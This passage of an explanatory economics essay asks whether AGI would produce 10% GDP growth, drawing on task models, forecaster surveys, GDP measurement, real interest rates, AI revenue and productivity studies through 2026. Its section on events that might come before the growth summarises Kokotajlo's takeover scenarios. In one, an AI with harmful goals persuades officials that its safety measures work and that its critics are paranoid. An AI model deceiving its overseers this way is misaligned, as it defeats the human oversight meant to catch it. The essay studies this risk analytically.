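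Some weak links would remain even with perfect robots. Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. If these fixed resources made up 5% of the economy's costs and everything else became unlimited, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that output could rise 20-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, or about 3.6-fold at 0.3. At 10% growth a year, the economy would reach those limits in about 31 and 13 years, so fixed resources would rule out infinite growth but still allow a long boom.

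Checking AI's work could also be a weak link. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that once AI can do most work, growth is limited by how much of that work people can verify. The cost of checking limited the gains on GDPval in the same way. Firms could skip the checks, and Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push them to do so. Output would then rise faster, and more errors would go unnoticed.

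Machines that met the survey definitions would work unaided, so verification could limit them only if laws or customers required a human signature.

### What economists and forecasters expect

Forecasters who considered very capable AI mostly expected growth well below 10%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners of 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual US growth of 2.5%. That was at least half a point above standard forecasts at the time, which were 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run, though the difference may not be due to AI.

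The survey also included a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the experts expected growth of around 4% in this scenario. They also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall to AI. The experts thought some of the labor freed by AI would leave the workforce, which would put the economy closer to the lower figures in the first table.

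Growth of 4% is twice the usual rate but less than half the 10% that Nadella's test requires. Someone who shares the experts' view might give the second premise a 20% chance instead of the 80% in the earlier example. With the other premises still at 80%, ordinary growth would lower their probability that AGI has arrived from 50% to 47%, compared with 33% in the earlier example.

The forecast is weaker evidence about the most demanding definitions of AGI, because AI that surpasses people at "many" tasks still leaves others for people to do. In the task model, those remaining tasks hold growth down. The experts also disagreed, mostly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and they have no relevant experience to draw on because no economy has ever automated most of its labor. Still, their answers show that a person can expect both very capable AI and ordinary-looking growth without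 contradiction, and that many specialists do.

### Which definitions imply 10% growth

The drop-in remote worker is the clearest example of AGI that might not bring 10% growth. Jobs that people can do from home earn 46% of US wages, and wages make up about 65% of business income, so these jobs account for roughly 30% of the economy. If this work became free and the displaced workers took no other jobs, output would rise by 17% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 and by 43% at 0.5. If they all took physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 38% and 75%. Spread over a decade, these gains would add between 1.5 and 5.8 percentage points to annual growth. Total growth would reach 10% only if the elasticity were as high as 0.5, every displaced worker found physical work and the whole change took about seven years.

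This leaves out research, which could change the answer. Much research is remote work, and if automated researchers made progress as fast as Aschenbrenner expected, they might soon design machines that could do physical work too. Growth could then reach 10% because of what the AI invented. That doesn't follow from the definition, though. It depends on how fast ideas get harder to find and how long it takes to build the robots.

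Mann's economic Turing test, which uses a threshold of half of all jobs weighted by wages, gives similar numbers. Those jobs make up about a third of the economy, the share Jones and Tonetti assign to cognitive labor. Making that labor free raises output by 19% to 50% at elasticities of substitution of 0.3 to 0.5, before anyone changes jobs.

The Charter definition implies almost nothing about growth. If it considers only the quality of the work, a system could qualify but be too expensive for most firms, and output would hardly change. If the system must also be cheaper than people, and the definition includes physical work, machines could take over more than half of the economy's labor, and fast adoption might bring several years of 10% growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition also implies little about growth because its cost limit is high.

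High-level machine intelligence and the full automation of labor differ from weaker definitions of AGI because they leave no task that requires a person. Once people had built enough of the machines, the economy could grow as fast as investment allowed. Most standard models then give growth of 10% or more, either soon or after some years of improvement in the machines. The exceptions are models in which land, energy or another fixed resource becomes scarce early, or in which the machines are barely cheaper than the people they replace. Anyone who says that such machines already exist and that anyone may use them needs to explain why growth is only 2%.

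## Whether GDP would record the change, and in time

The growth argument's third premise is that if AI raised output by 10% a year, GDP statistics would record the rise. Haircuts, steel and software have no common unit except money, so statisticians add them up using prices. Their choice of prices matters most when some products suddenly become much cheaper, as many would if AGI could make them.

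### How statisticians calculate real growth

Statisticians mostly observe spending and prices, and work out quantities from them. For each kind of product, they divide the change in spending by the change in a price index, which tracks what comparable items cost. If spending on a product halves while its price falls by 95%, people must be buying ten times as much. Statisticians then combine the products' growth rates into one figure, giving more weight to products that people spend more on.

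Suppose an economy produces two goods, A and B. AI makes A much cheaper every year and multiplies its output by ten, while B hardly changes.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of A | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Price of A | $1 | $0.05 | $0.0025 |
| Units of B | 90 | 92 | 94 |
| Price of B | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| A's share of spending | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Growth at the previous year's prices | | 92% | 48% |
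| Growth at the current year's prices | | 7% | 5% |
| Growth by the Fisher index | | 43% | 25% |

At year 1 prices, output grows from $100 to $192 in the second year, because all 100 units of A count for a dollar each. At year 2 prices, it grows only from $90.50 to $97, because a unit of A now counts for five cents. Both prices are reasonable, since a buyer would have paid a dollar for one more unit of A in year 1 but only five cents in year 2. US GDP uses the Fisher index, which multiplies the two growth factors and takes the square root:

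√(1.92 × 1.072) ≈ 1.43, or growth of 43%

In year 3, A's output again grows tenfold and its price again falls by 95%, but recorded growth drops to 25% because the share of spending that goes to A has halved. If the pattern continued, growth would be 14%, 8% and 5% in the next three years. As with weak links, it would eventually be limited by the good that stays scarce, and would approach B's 2%.

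The slowdown correctly reflects that people who already have 1,000 units of A would pay almost nothing for another. But a technology that transforms a few products therefore raises recorded growth mainly in its early years. For growth to stay at 10%, AI would have to keep making other products cheaper, including some that people still spend a lot on.

The result also depends on whether the statisticians notice the fall in A's price. Suppose their price index covers only B. Total spending falls from $100 to $97 in the second year and the price of B stays the same, so they record a 3% fall in output even though A's output grows tenfold. Real price indexes do miss new products. US statisticians did not add cell phones to the consumer price index until 1998, about 15 years after the first commercial service.

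### Free services and better quality

Some products are free from the day they appear, so statisticians have no falling price to record. If a household has a free AI system prepare its tax return instead of paying an accountant $300, it gets the same return, but $300 of spending disappears from GDP.

GDP can also miss improvements in quality. Statisticians adjust the price of computers for speed and memory, but they rarely adjust the price of a doctor's appointment for the accuracy of the diagnosis. They also value most government services at cost, so if AI let public schools teach equally well with half the staff, measured output would fall.

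Economists can estimate the value of a free service by asking how much money people would accept to give it up. In a 2019 study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers found that the median American wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year, $8,400 to go without email and $3,600 to go without digital maps. These benefits took about two decades to build up, so the figure for search engines averages about $900 of new benefit per person each year.

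A single service has a small effect on growth. Brynjolfsson, Collis and other economists calculated that counting Facebook's benefits would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth. In 2025 Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI had given Americans $97 billion of benefits in 2024 beyond what they paid for it, or about 0.3% of GDP.

If actual growth were 10% and published growth were 2%, uncounted benefits would have to grow by about 8% of GDP in a year. In the United States, that is roughly $2.4 trillion, or $9,000 per adult, and the increase would have to be even larger the next year. The $2.4 trillion is about 25 times the estimated benefit of generative AI in 2024. A free AI doctor or lawyer might be worth thousands of dollars a year to a household, so much of AGI's benefit could go uncounted. But people would notice gains of $9,000 a year, even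 if GDP did not include them.

Judging by the past, unmeasured quality improvements are also too small to hide such a boom. In 1996 a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that new products and better quality caused the US consumer price index to overstate inflation by 0.6 percentage points a year. Measured real growth in consumer spending was therefore too low by about the same amount. A constant error also cannot hide an acceleration, because it lowers measured growth by the same amount before and after.

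### New goods and slow growth after full automation

In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), Philip Trammell argues that GDP has a deeper problem that better measurement can't fix. Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by spending. A new good that grows more slowly than the others pulls the average down, even though people are better off for having it.

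In one of his examples, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1% a year once they are established. As food becomes plentiful, people spend a growing share of their money on quartets, and GDP growth falls toward 1%. People have the music and as much food as they would have had without it, but real GDP is lower than it would have been.

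In February 2025 Trammell applied the same idea to automation:

1. At first the economy makes a single good, and output grows by 2% a year.
2. A new technology automates all production and also makes a second good possible. Productivity then rises by 30% a year for both goods. People would rather have the second good than more of the first, so all the extra capacity goes into the second. GDP grows by 30% a year.
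3. After about 16 years, the economy makes 66 units of the second good for every unit of the first. Productivity then stops improving for the second good but doubles every year for the first. The first good is only 1/67 of spending, so GDP growth is 100%/67, or about 1.5%.

In the last step, a fully automated economy grows more slowly than it did before automation. But GDP first grows by 30% a year for 16 years, and statisticians would record that growth. The example therefore shows that slow growth could follow AGI, which is a problem for anyone who looks at the statistics decades later, but it doesn't show that AGI could arrive without a surge in growth.

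In another of Trammell's models, GDP growth stays constant even though the output of every good rises without limit. Each good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but on a different date, and as it does, people shift their spending to goods that are still scarce. Readers, for example, can get endless free copies of *The Canterbury Tales* but pay for new novels. Trammell tentatively suggests that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady.

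One might object that these examples were chosen to fit the conclusion, since there is no obvious reason for the output of newer goods to grow more slowly. Computer chips are newer than concerts, and their output has grown far faster. Trammell accepts this but gives two reasons why more variety could slow growth. Researchers have to divide their effort among more products. Producers also often learn by making things, so they improve slowly at products they still make in small numbers.

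Another objection is that the effect is just Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of slow-improving activities such as live music to take up a growing share of spending as other things become cheaper. Trammell agrees that the mechanism is nearly the same. But economists usually expect cost disease to limit growth from AI because some work will still require people. In his examples, machines do all the work, and growth can still be slow because the technology that automates production of the old goods also creates new ones.

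A critic replied that people's wants would then cause the slowdown, and that it would have come eventually without AI. Trammell answered that full automation would probably change which products people invent, as well as how fast they make them, so the slowdown could easily coincide with full automation. He added that he would be surprised if this effect alone outweighed the faster production of everything else.

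Trammell also thinks fast growth is likely. He sees a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, permanently limits growth before the growth rate has risen more than tenfold. Including the slower outcomes under full automation, he gives even odds that growth peaks at no more than ten times its current rate, or 20–30%. His median forecast for peak growth is therefore far above Nadella's 10%.

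The third premise therefore seems fairly safe for the first years after AI comes into wide use. Free services, better quality and the uncounted investment behind the J-curve could together hide one or two percentage points of growth, but probably not eight. In the earlier example, raising confidence in this premise from 80% to 95% would lower the final probability that AGI has arrived from 33% to 28%. The premise is weaker over several decades, because new goods could pull recorded growth back down in that time.

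### Events that might come before the growth

Accurate statistics could still arrive too late to be useful. The US government publishes its first estimate of quarterly GDP about a month after the quarter ends and revises it for years. The AI forecaster Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that the economy itself could cause a much longer delay.

Daniel Kokotajlo's main concern is what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI could cause both this loss of control and faster growth, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. He sees no reason to expect them to happen together, and several reasons why the loss of control might come first:

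- **Cost.** To speed up the world economy, AI may have to be cheaper than people in a great many jobs. A single system that cost $1 million a day could be worth the money to a political faction trying to take power.
- **Speed.** Companies have to design products, test them and build factories before growth rises. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire in about two years.
- **A lower bar.** An AI system with harmful goals would not need an army. It might only have to persuade officials that its safety measures worked and that its critics were paranoid.
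- **Secrecy.** Rival powers might keep their best AI for themselves, so that little of it reached the market.

He also points out that European powers already ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, while growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. But Britain's population, a rough guide to its output at the time, grew by about 0.4% a year from 1500 to 1700, nearly three times as fast as in the previous five centuries. National statistics might therefore have given an earlier warning than world figures.

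The comments on Kokotajlo's essay mostly support him. Matthew Barnett quotes the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write in a textbook that a major new technology can reduce output at first because the economy has to restructure. Vaniver objects to Kokotajlo's remark that dozens of groups could cause a global catastrophe while none could accelerate world growth. Vaniver points out that the countries with weapons capable of causing such a catastrophe are also trying to get richer. Kokotajlo replies that by acceleration he means growth of about 9% a year or more, which is close to Nadella's benchmark.

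The strongest disagreement comes from Paul Christiano, who predicted a slow takeoff. In a later review of his own essay, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano argued that companies can develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so each generation could affect the economy in the months or years before a much better one appears. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind. Although software spreads faster than factories, Christiano's argument still requires customers to adopt AI products quickly, which is the first premise of the growth argument.

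Another objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some extra growth should come before a catastrophe. Kokotajlo replies, in a version of *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that responds to objections, that faster growth might require AI to automate something like 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI might also be able to do the tasks needed to take control. The 30% is only an illustration. Even if a small economic effect did come first, it might not serve as a warning, because half a point of extra growth would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year.

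The argument is a much stronger objection to using growth as a warning sign than to using it to define AGI. If "AGI" means AI that brings 10% growth, the definition still holds even if something terrible could happen earlier. But under that definition, nobody should wait for AGI before taking precautions. OpenAI's Charter, for example, promises help to a rival that is close to AGI, and growth figures could not trigger that promise in time.

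Some of Kokotajlo's scenarios also weaken the argument that slow growth means AGI doesn't exist. In one, a government and a technology company build a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It would meet some readings of the Charter definition without affecting GDP much. Other scenarios involve weaker AI that helps a group of people win power or makes public debate much worse, which would be a reason to worry but not evidence that AGI existed.

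### Interest rates as an earlier signal

Financial markets might react before the economy does, because investors try to predict growth decades ahead. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, proposed watching real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. In both cases lenders would demand a higher return. A standard approximation is

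real interest rate ≈ impatience + (*γ* × expected growth in consumption per person) + yearly risk of extinction

where *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1% and a *γ* of 1, consumption growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 10% implies 11%. With a *γ* of 2, growth of 10% implies 21%. The formula leaves out uncertainty, which makes people save more and lowers the rate.

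In early 2023, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Real rates have risen since. The United States sells bonds whose payments increase with inflation, so their yields are real interest rates. The 10-year yield was 1.84% at an auction in November 2025 (Enna, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*, 2025) and 2.91% by December 2, 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). At an August 2026 auction, the yield on 30-year bonds was the highest since October 2001 (Tipswatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026).

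These yields are still far from 11%. In a March 2026 interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center), Halperin said that a 30-year real rate of 2.75% was within historical norms and far below what it would be if markets expected 30% growth. He thought growth above 10% would also raise rates a lot, but that an expected increase to 5% would be hard to detect.

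However, low rates are limited evidence about what lenders expect, because a bond's price depends on every outcome they consider possible. Suppose lenders see a 20% chance that money will be worthless to them in 30 years, because they will be dead or already have everything they want. They would pay about 20% less for a 30-year bond, which would raise its yield by only about three quarters of a percentage point. A 50% chance would add only about 2.4 points. Real rates near 3% are therefore good evidence that investors do not consider such an outcome nearly certain, but investors could still see a substantial minority chance of it.

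By the same calculation, the rise in the 10-year yield since November 2025 is what one would see if lenders had come to believe in a 10% chance of such an outcome within ten years. But there are more ordinary explanations:

- Tipswatch attributes most of the rise in 2026 to a surge in inflation.
- Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, blames the US budget deficit and finds little role for AI investment.
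- Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh considers borrowing by AI companies part of the cause, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*. The largest cloud companies issued $121 billion of bonds in 2025 and were on pace for far more in 2026.

*AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that both AI companies and governments were selling more bonds as real yields rose in several major economies. Borrowing to build data centers shows that companies expect AI to be profitable, but not necessarily that they expect AGI. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) adds that weaker housing investment has so far offset the AI boom, so private investment has been roughly flat as a share of US GDP since 2018.

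Economists also disagree about whether expected growth raises real rates in practice. Stephen Miran, a former White House economist, argued that high rates reflected coming rapid growth. In response, Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026) cites a chart from a 2016 study that suggests otherwise. Chow and colleagues have since found a positive relationship between expected growth and real rates across countries, using rates on longer loans than most earlier studies did.

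The most direct evidence about AI suggests the opposite. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released new models. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

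Read literally, the formula implies that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi mention other explanations, in which yields fall even though investors expect faster growth. For example, AI might mainly enrich wealthy people who save much of their income, or it might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. The results suggest that investors take AI's effects seriously, but also make the level of interest rates harder to interpret.

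Blockworks describes two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca that reach opposite conclusions about interest rates. In one, people rush to invest before AI takes over most paid work, and rates rise. In the other, the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero while economic growth rises from 2% to 11%. If the second paper is right, growth could be about to pass Nadella's benchmark without interest rates rising first.

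New goods complicate this signal as well. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) disputes Chow and colleagues' argument on the grounds that economic growth "is not really one thing." If growth only made today's goods cheaper, people who expected it would have less reason to save. But if they expected AI to produce treatments that added 20 healthy years to their lives, they might save more to afford them, which would lower interest rates.

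### Revenue as an earlier signal

AI companies' revenue tracks AI use more directly, because customers have to pay. It can also grow very fast before it noticeably affects GDP. According to Halperin, Anthropic's revenue grew roughly tenfold in 2025, from about $1 billion a year to nearly $10 billion. Another year at that pace would bring it to about $100 billion, still only about 0.3% of US GDP. Two more years would bring it to $10 trillion, or about a third of GDP. Growth that fast must therefore either slow within a few years or become obvious in the national accounts, and company accounts would show sooner which was happening.

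Revenue is better evidence for wide use of AI than against it, because competition can keep revenue low even when AI does a great deal of work. Revenue can also be high for reasons that have little to do with AI's effect on the economy, such as customers experimenting or start-ups spending investors' money. Adding up companies' revenue also counts some sales twice, like the flour and the bread on the imaginary island. For example, a firm that sells a programming assistant may pay much of the price to the company whose model it uses.

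Fast revenue growth also doesn't require AGI. Halperin finds it plausible that AI companies will keep growing quickly, in a boom like that of the late 1990s, without economic growth reaching 30% in the next five years.

The stock market value of AI companies could give an even earlier signal, because it reflects the profits that investors expect. Kokotajlo considers it a significantly better guide than GDP. But share prices also respond to interest rates and to changes in enthusiasm. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, although the internet later changed the economy much as its supporters had predicted. Halperin also points out that a risk of extinction would lower share prices, because investors could not benefit from their shares if they were dead. If investors expected both faster growth and a greater risk of extinction,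 share prices might hardly move.

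## What the statistics show so far

The growth argument's fourth premise is that GDP statistics have not shown growth rising to about 10% a year. This was clearly true in late 2026, when neither the world nor the rich countries as a group were growing even half that fast.

### Output and productivity in 2026

| Measure | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| World real GDP | 2026, forecast | 3.1% |
| Advanced economies' real GDP | 2026, forecast | 2.1% |
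| US real GDP | Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Euro area real GDP | Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 1.3% |
| US labor productivity | Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| US total factor productivity | 2025 | 0.8% |

The US and euro area GDP figures come from Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% and employment stable in the euro area* (2026). Kurtenbach's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports the International Monetary Fund's forecasts. World growth was 3.5% in 2025, so it slowed in the year that Brockman welcomed people to the "AGI era." The IMF assumes that oil prices will rise by nearly 41% in 2026, and its economists think the AI boom is offsetting some of the damage. Growth might have been somewhat higher without the oil shock, but not seven or eight points higher.

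Some headlines gave a much higher US figure. Real GDP grew at an annualized rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), which means output rose by about 1.1% in the quarter itself. Annualized rates vary a great deal from quarter to quarter. Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows 4% in the second quarter of 2025, 0.2% in the fourth quarter of that year, and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

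Labor productivity also looked strong in the third quarter, rising at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). BLS calculated this figure on November 5, before BEA raised its estimate of GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. If all the extra output came from the business sector and the estimate of hours worked doesn't change, the quarterly rate would rise to about 4.8%, and growth over the year would rise from 2.1% to about 2.4%.

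Either yearly figure is close to normal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts average productivity growth at 2.2% a year since 1947, 1.5% from 2007 to 2019, and 2.2% since late 2019. The recent rate is faster than in the 2010s but slower than in the last technology boom, from 1995 to 2005, when businesses were putting computers and the internet to use and productivity grew about 3% a year.

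Total factor productivity shows less sign of a boom. It grew by 0.8% in 2025, after 1.5% in 2024 and 1.6% in 2023, according to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Output per hour grew by 2.2% in 2025, so about 1.4 percentage points came from more capital per hour and a more skilled workforce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that capital grew by 2.7% and labor by 1.1%. The capital figure includes part of AI's contribution.

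### Growth from building AI

Most of the measurable effect of AI on growth so far comes from building data centers, and imports make it easy to overstate.

Suppose an American company spends $100 billion on data centers, including $70 billion on imported chips and equipment. Investment rises by $100 billion, but statisticians subtract the $70 billion of imports because they are not American output, so GDP rises by $30 billion. The contribution to growth depends on how much spending changes from the year before. If the company spends the same amount the next year, the spending adds nothing to that year's growth.

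Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter of 2026, US investment in computers and software added about as much to GDP growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, which mostly uses American labor, and includes some computers and software that had nothing to do with AI.

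Published estimates of the effect differ mainly in what they count:

- Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI-related investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).
- PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) describes a report that AI-related developments could be behind about a third of growth. With growth a little above 2%, that is roughly 0.7 points.
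- Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that the building of data centers had raised the level of GDP by only about 0.3% in total. The rise in share prices that came with it, which makes shareholders spend more, brought the total to 0.6%.

Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to simulate what would have happened without the AI boom. This method is better than adding up AI spending because it accounts for imports and the response of interest rates. When AI companies compete for workers and materials in an economy already at full employment, the Federal Reserve keeps rates higher, and people build fewer houses. Furman cautions that his result comes from a single model. If the 0.3% built up over three years, it added about a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth.

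Messer argues that growth would look even flatter without data center spending. He cites more than $300 billion of spending by the largest cloud companies in 2025, about 1% of US GDP, but he doesn't subtract imported equipment, which doesn't add to GDP. Furman estimates that growth would have been about the same without the data center boom.

### Growth from using AI

Estimates of the gain from using AI are also small, and less certain. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming regularly ask American workers how much time generative AI saves them. In November 2025 they put the saving at 1.6% of all work hours, and calculated that AI might have raised labor productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release three years earlier, or a little under half a percentage point a year. This estimate is probably near the top of the plausible range, because people can misjudge the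 time they save and may not spend it on more work.

Furman's simulation leaves out any such gain. He thinks AI has begun to raise productivity a little, with signs visible "if you squint," but he calls those signs debatable. In mid-2026, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues similarly found small effects on productivity so far in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, and attributed the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI.

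### The dispute over a take-off

Erik Brynjolfsson, who developed the productivity J-curve with Rock and Syverson, disagrees. He argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that an AI productivity take-off had become visible. New payroll data had just lowered the estimate of jobs added in 2025 by about 400,000, while forecasters still expected strong output growth for the end of the year. He estimated from these figures that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the 1.4% average of the previous decade, and suggested that firms were starting to benefit from years of uncounted investment in AI.

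Other data available at the time supported the same conclusion. Batten calculated in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* that productivity had grown by 2.7% a year since the start of 2023.

The official figures that followed supported only half of Brynjolfsson's case. In March, BLS did reduce its estimate of hours worked, and it raised its estimate of productivity growth for 2024 to 3.0%. But output at the end of 2025 was weaker than forecasters had expected, and BLS put productivity growth for the year at 2.2%, slower than in 2024 and no faster than the average since 1947.

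Sceptics point first to the size of the revisions. The table compares the annual rate of productivity growth that BLS first published for each quarter with a later estimate.

| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Trading Economics says the growth estimate for the end of 2025 was cut because output was lower, and Quartz (2026) gives the same reason for the cut in early 2026. A typical revision changed the quarterly rate by more than half a percentage point, which is as much as many economists expect AI to add to growth. Anyone who announces a take-off in growth after one or two good quarters may have to retract the claim a few weeks later.

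Hiring is another reason for doubt. In the third quarter of 2026, business output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% while hours grew by 0.1%. AI could explain this, but firms often meet rising demand with their existing staff and hire only once they expect the demand to last. Output per hour then jumps without any new technology. Furman thinks the AI boom has pushed demand above what the economy can sustain, so building AI could raise measured productivity for a while even if using it did not. But Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) reported that a lack of hiring might also be limiting productivity, perhaps because workers who can't change jobs stay where they are less useful.

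The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. The recent year with the fastest growth was 2024, when few firms used AI intensively and the available models were much weaker. If AI were the main cause, one would expect growth to have risen further as the models improved and more people used them, but it was slower in 2025 and over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

Brynjolfsson could still be right that something has changed, since productivity grew by an average of 2.4% a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. But the dispute hardly affects the growth argument, because even his estimate of 2.7% is below the average for 1995 to 2005, and nobody on either side thinks the economy is growing at close to 10%.

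### Experiments with AI users

Studies of individual tasks often find much larger gains. In an experiment published in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave about 450 professionals short writing tasks and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant to different teams at different times. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, with beginners gaining the most and the best agents almost nothing.

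A METR study found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. In early 2025, METR had 16 of them complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterward believed it had made them 20% faster. This is a reason to be careful with estimates based on workers' own reports.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first study were now about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though both results were also statistically compatible with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and some held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. Recruiting people who are willing to work without AI gets harder as the tools improve.

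### How large gains become small ones

A gain on one task shrinks at every step on the way to the national figures. A rough estimate, like Acemoglu's, multiplies shares by savings:

gain in output per hour = share of work done by AI users × share of their time spent on suitable tasks × time saved on those tasks × share of saved time that produces something more

Suppose AI users do 40% of an economy's work and spend a quarter of their time on tasks that suit AI. AI saves 30% of the time on those tasks, and two thirds of the saved time goes into extra output. The gain is

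0.40 × 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.67 ≈ 0.02, or 2%

If it took four years to reach this point, AI added half a percentage point a year to growth. The experiments measure only the 30% figure. The other three numbers depend on firms and workers, and weak links could reduce the gain further. For example, a programmer who writes code faster may have to wait longer for a colleague to review it.

Denmark has the best records for checking whether these gains appear in ordinary workplaces. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to change, such as accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

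Users reported saving 2.8% of their working time on average, much less than in most experiments. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations. In the first version of their paper, in 2025, they could rule out average effects larger than 1%. In a later version, which extended to two years after chatbots arrived, they ruled out effects larger than 2%. Chatbots also created new tasks for about 8% of workers, including teachers who had to check whether pupils had used ChatGPT for their homework.

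Chatbots could still have raised output despite these results. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3–7% of the time savings reached workers as higher pay. A saving of 2.8% would then raise pay by at most 0.2%, too little to detect even in these records. Employers or customers may have received the rest of the benefit.

In February 2026, Nicholas Bloom, Steven Davis and other economists published a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the executives' firms used AI, but more than 80% of firms reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, a little under half a percentage point a year.

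None of this research covers the models of late 2026. The Danish surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, and even METR's second experiment ended before GPT-6 Astra appeared. The studies are better evidence about why growth was ordinary up to 2025 than about what will happen next.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign that AI may be replacing workers is in the employment data for young people. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. In a November update, they put the fall at 16%. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

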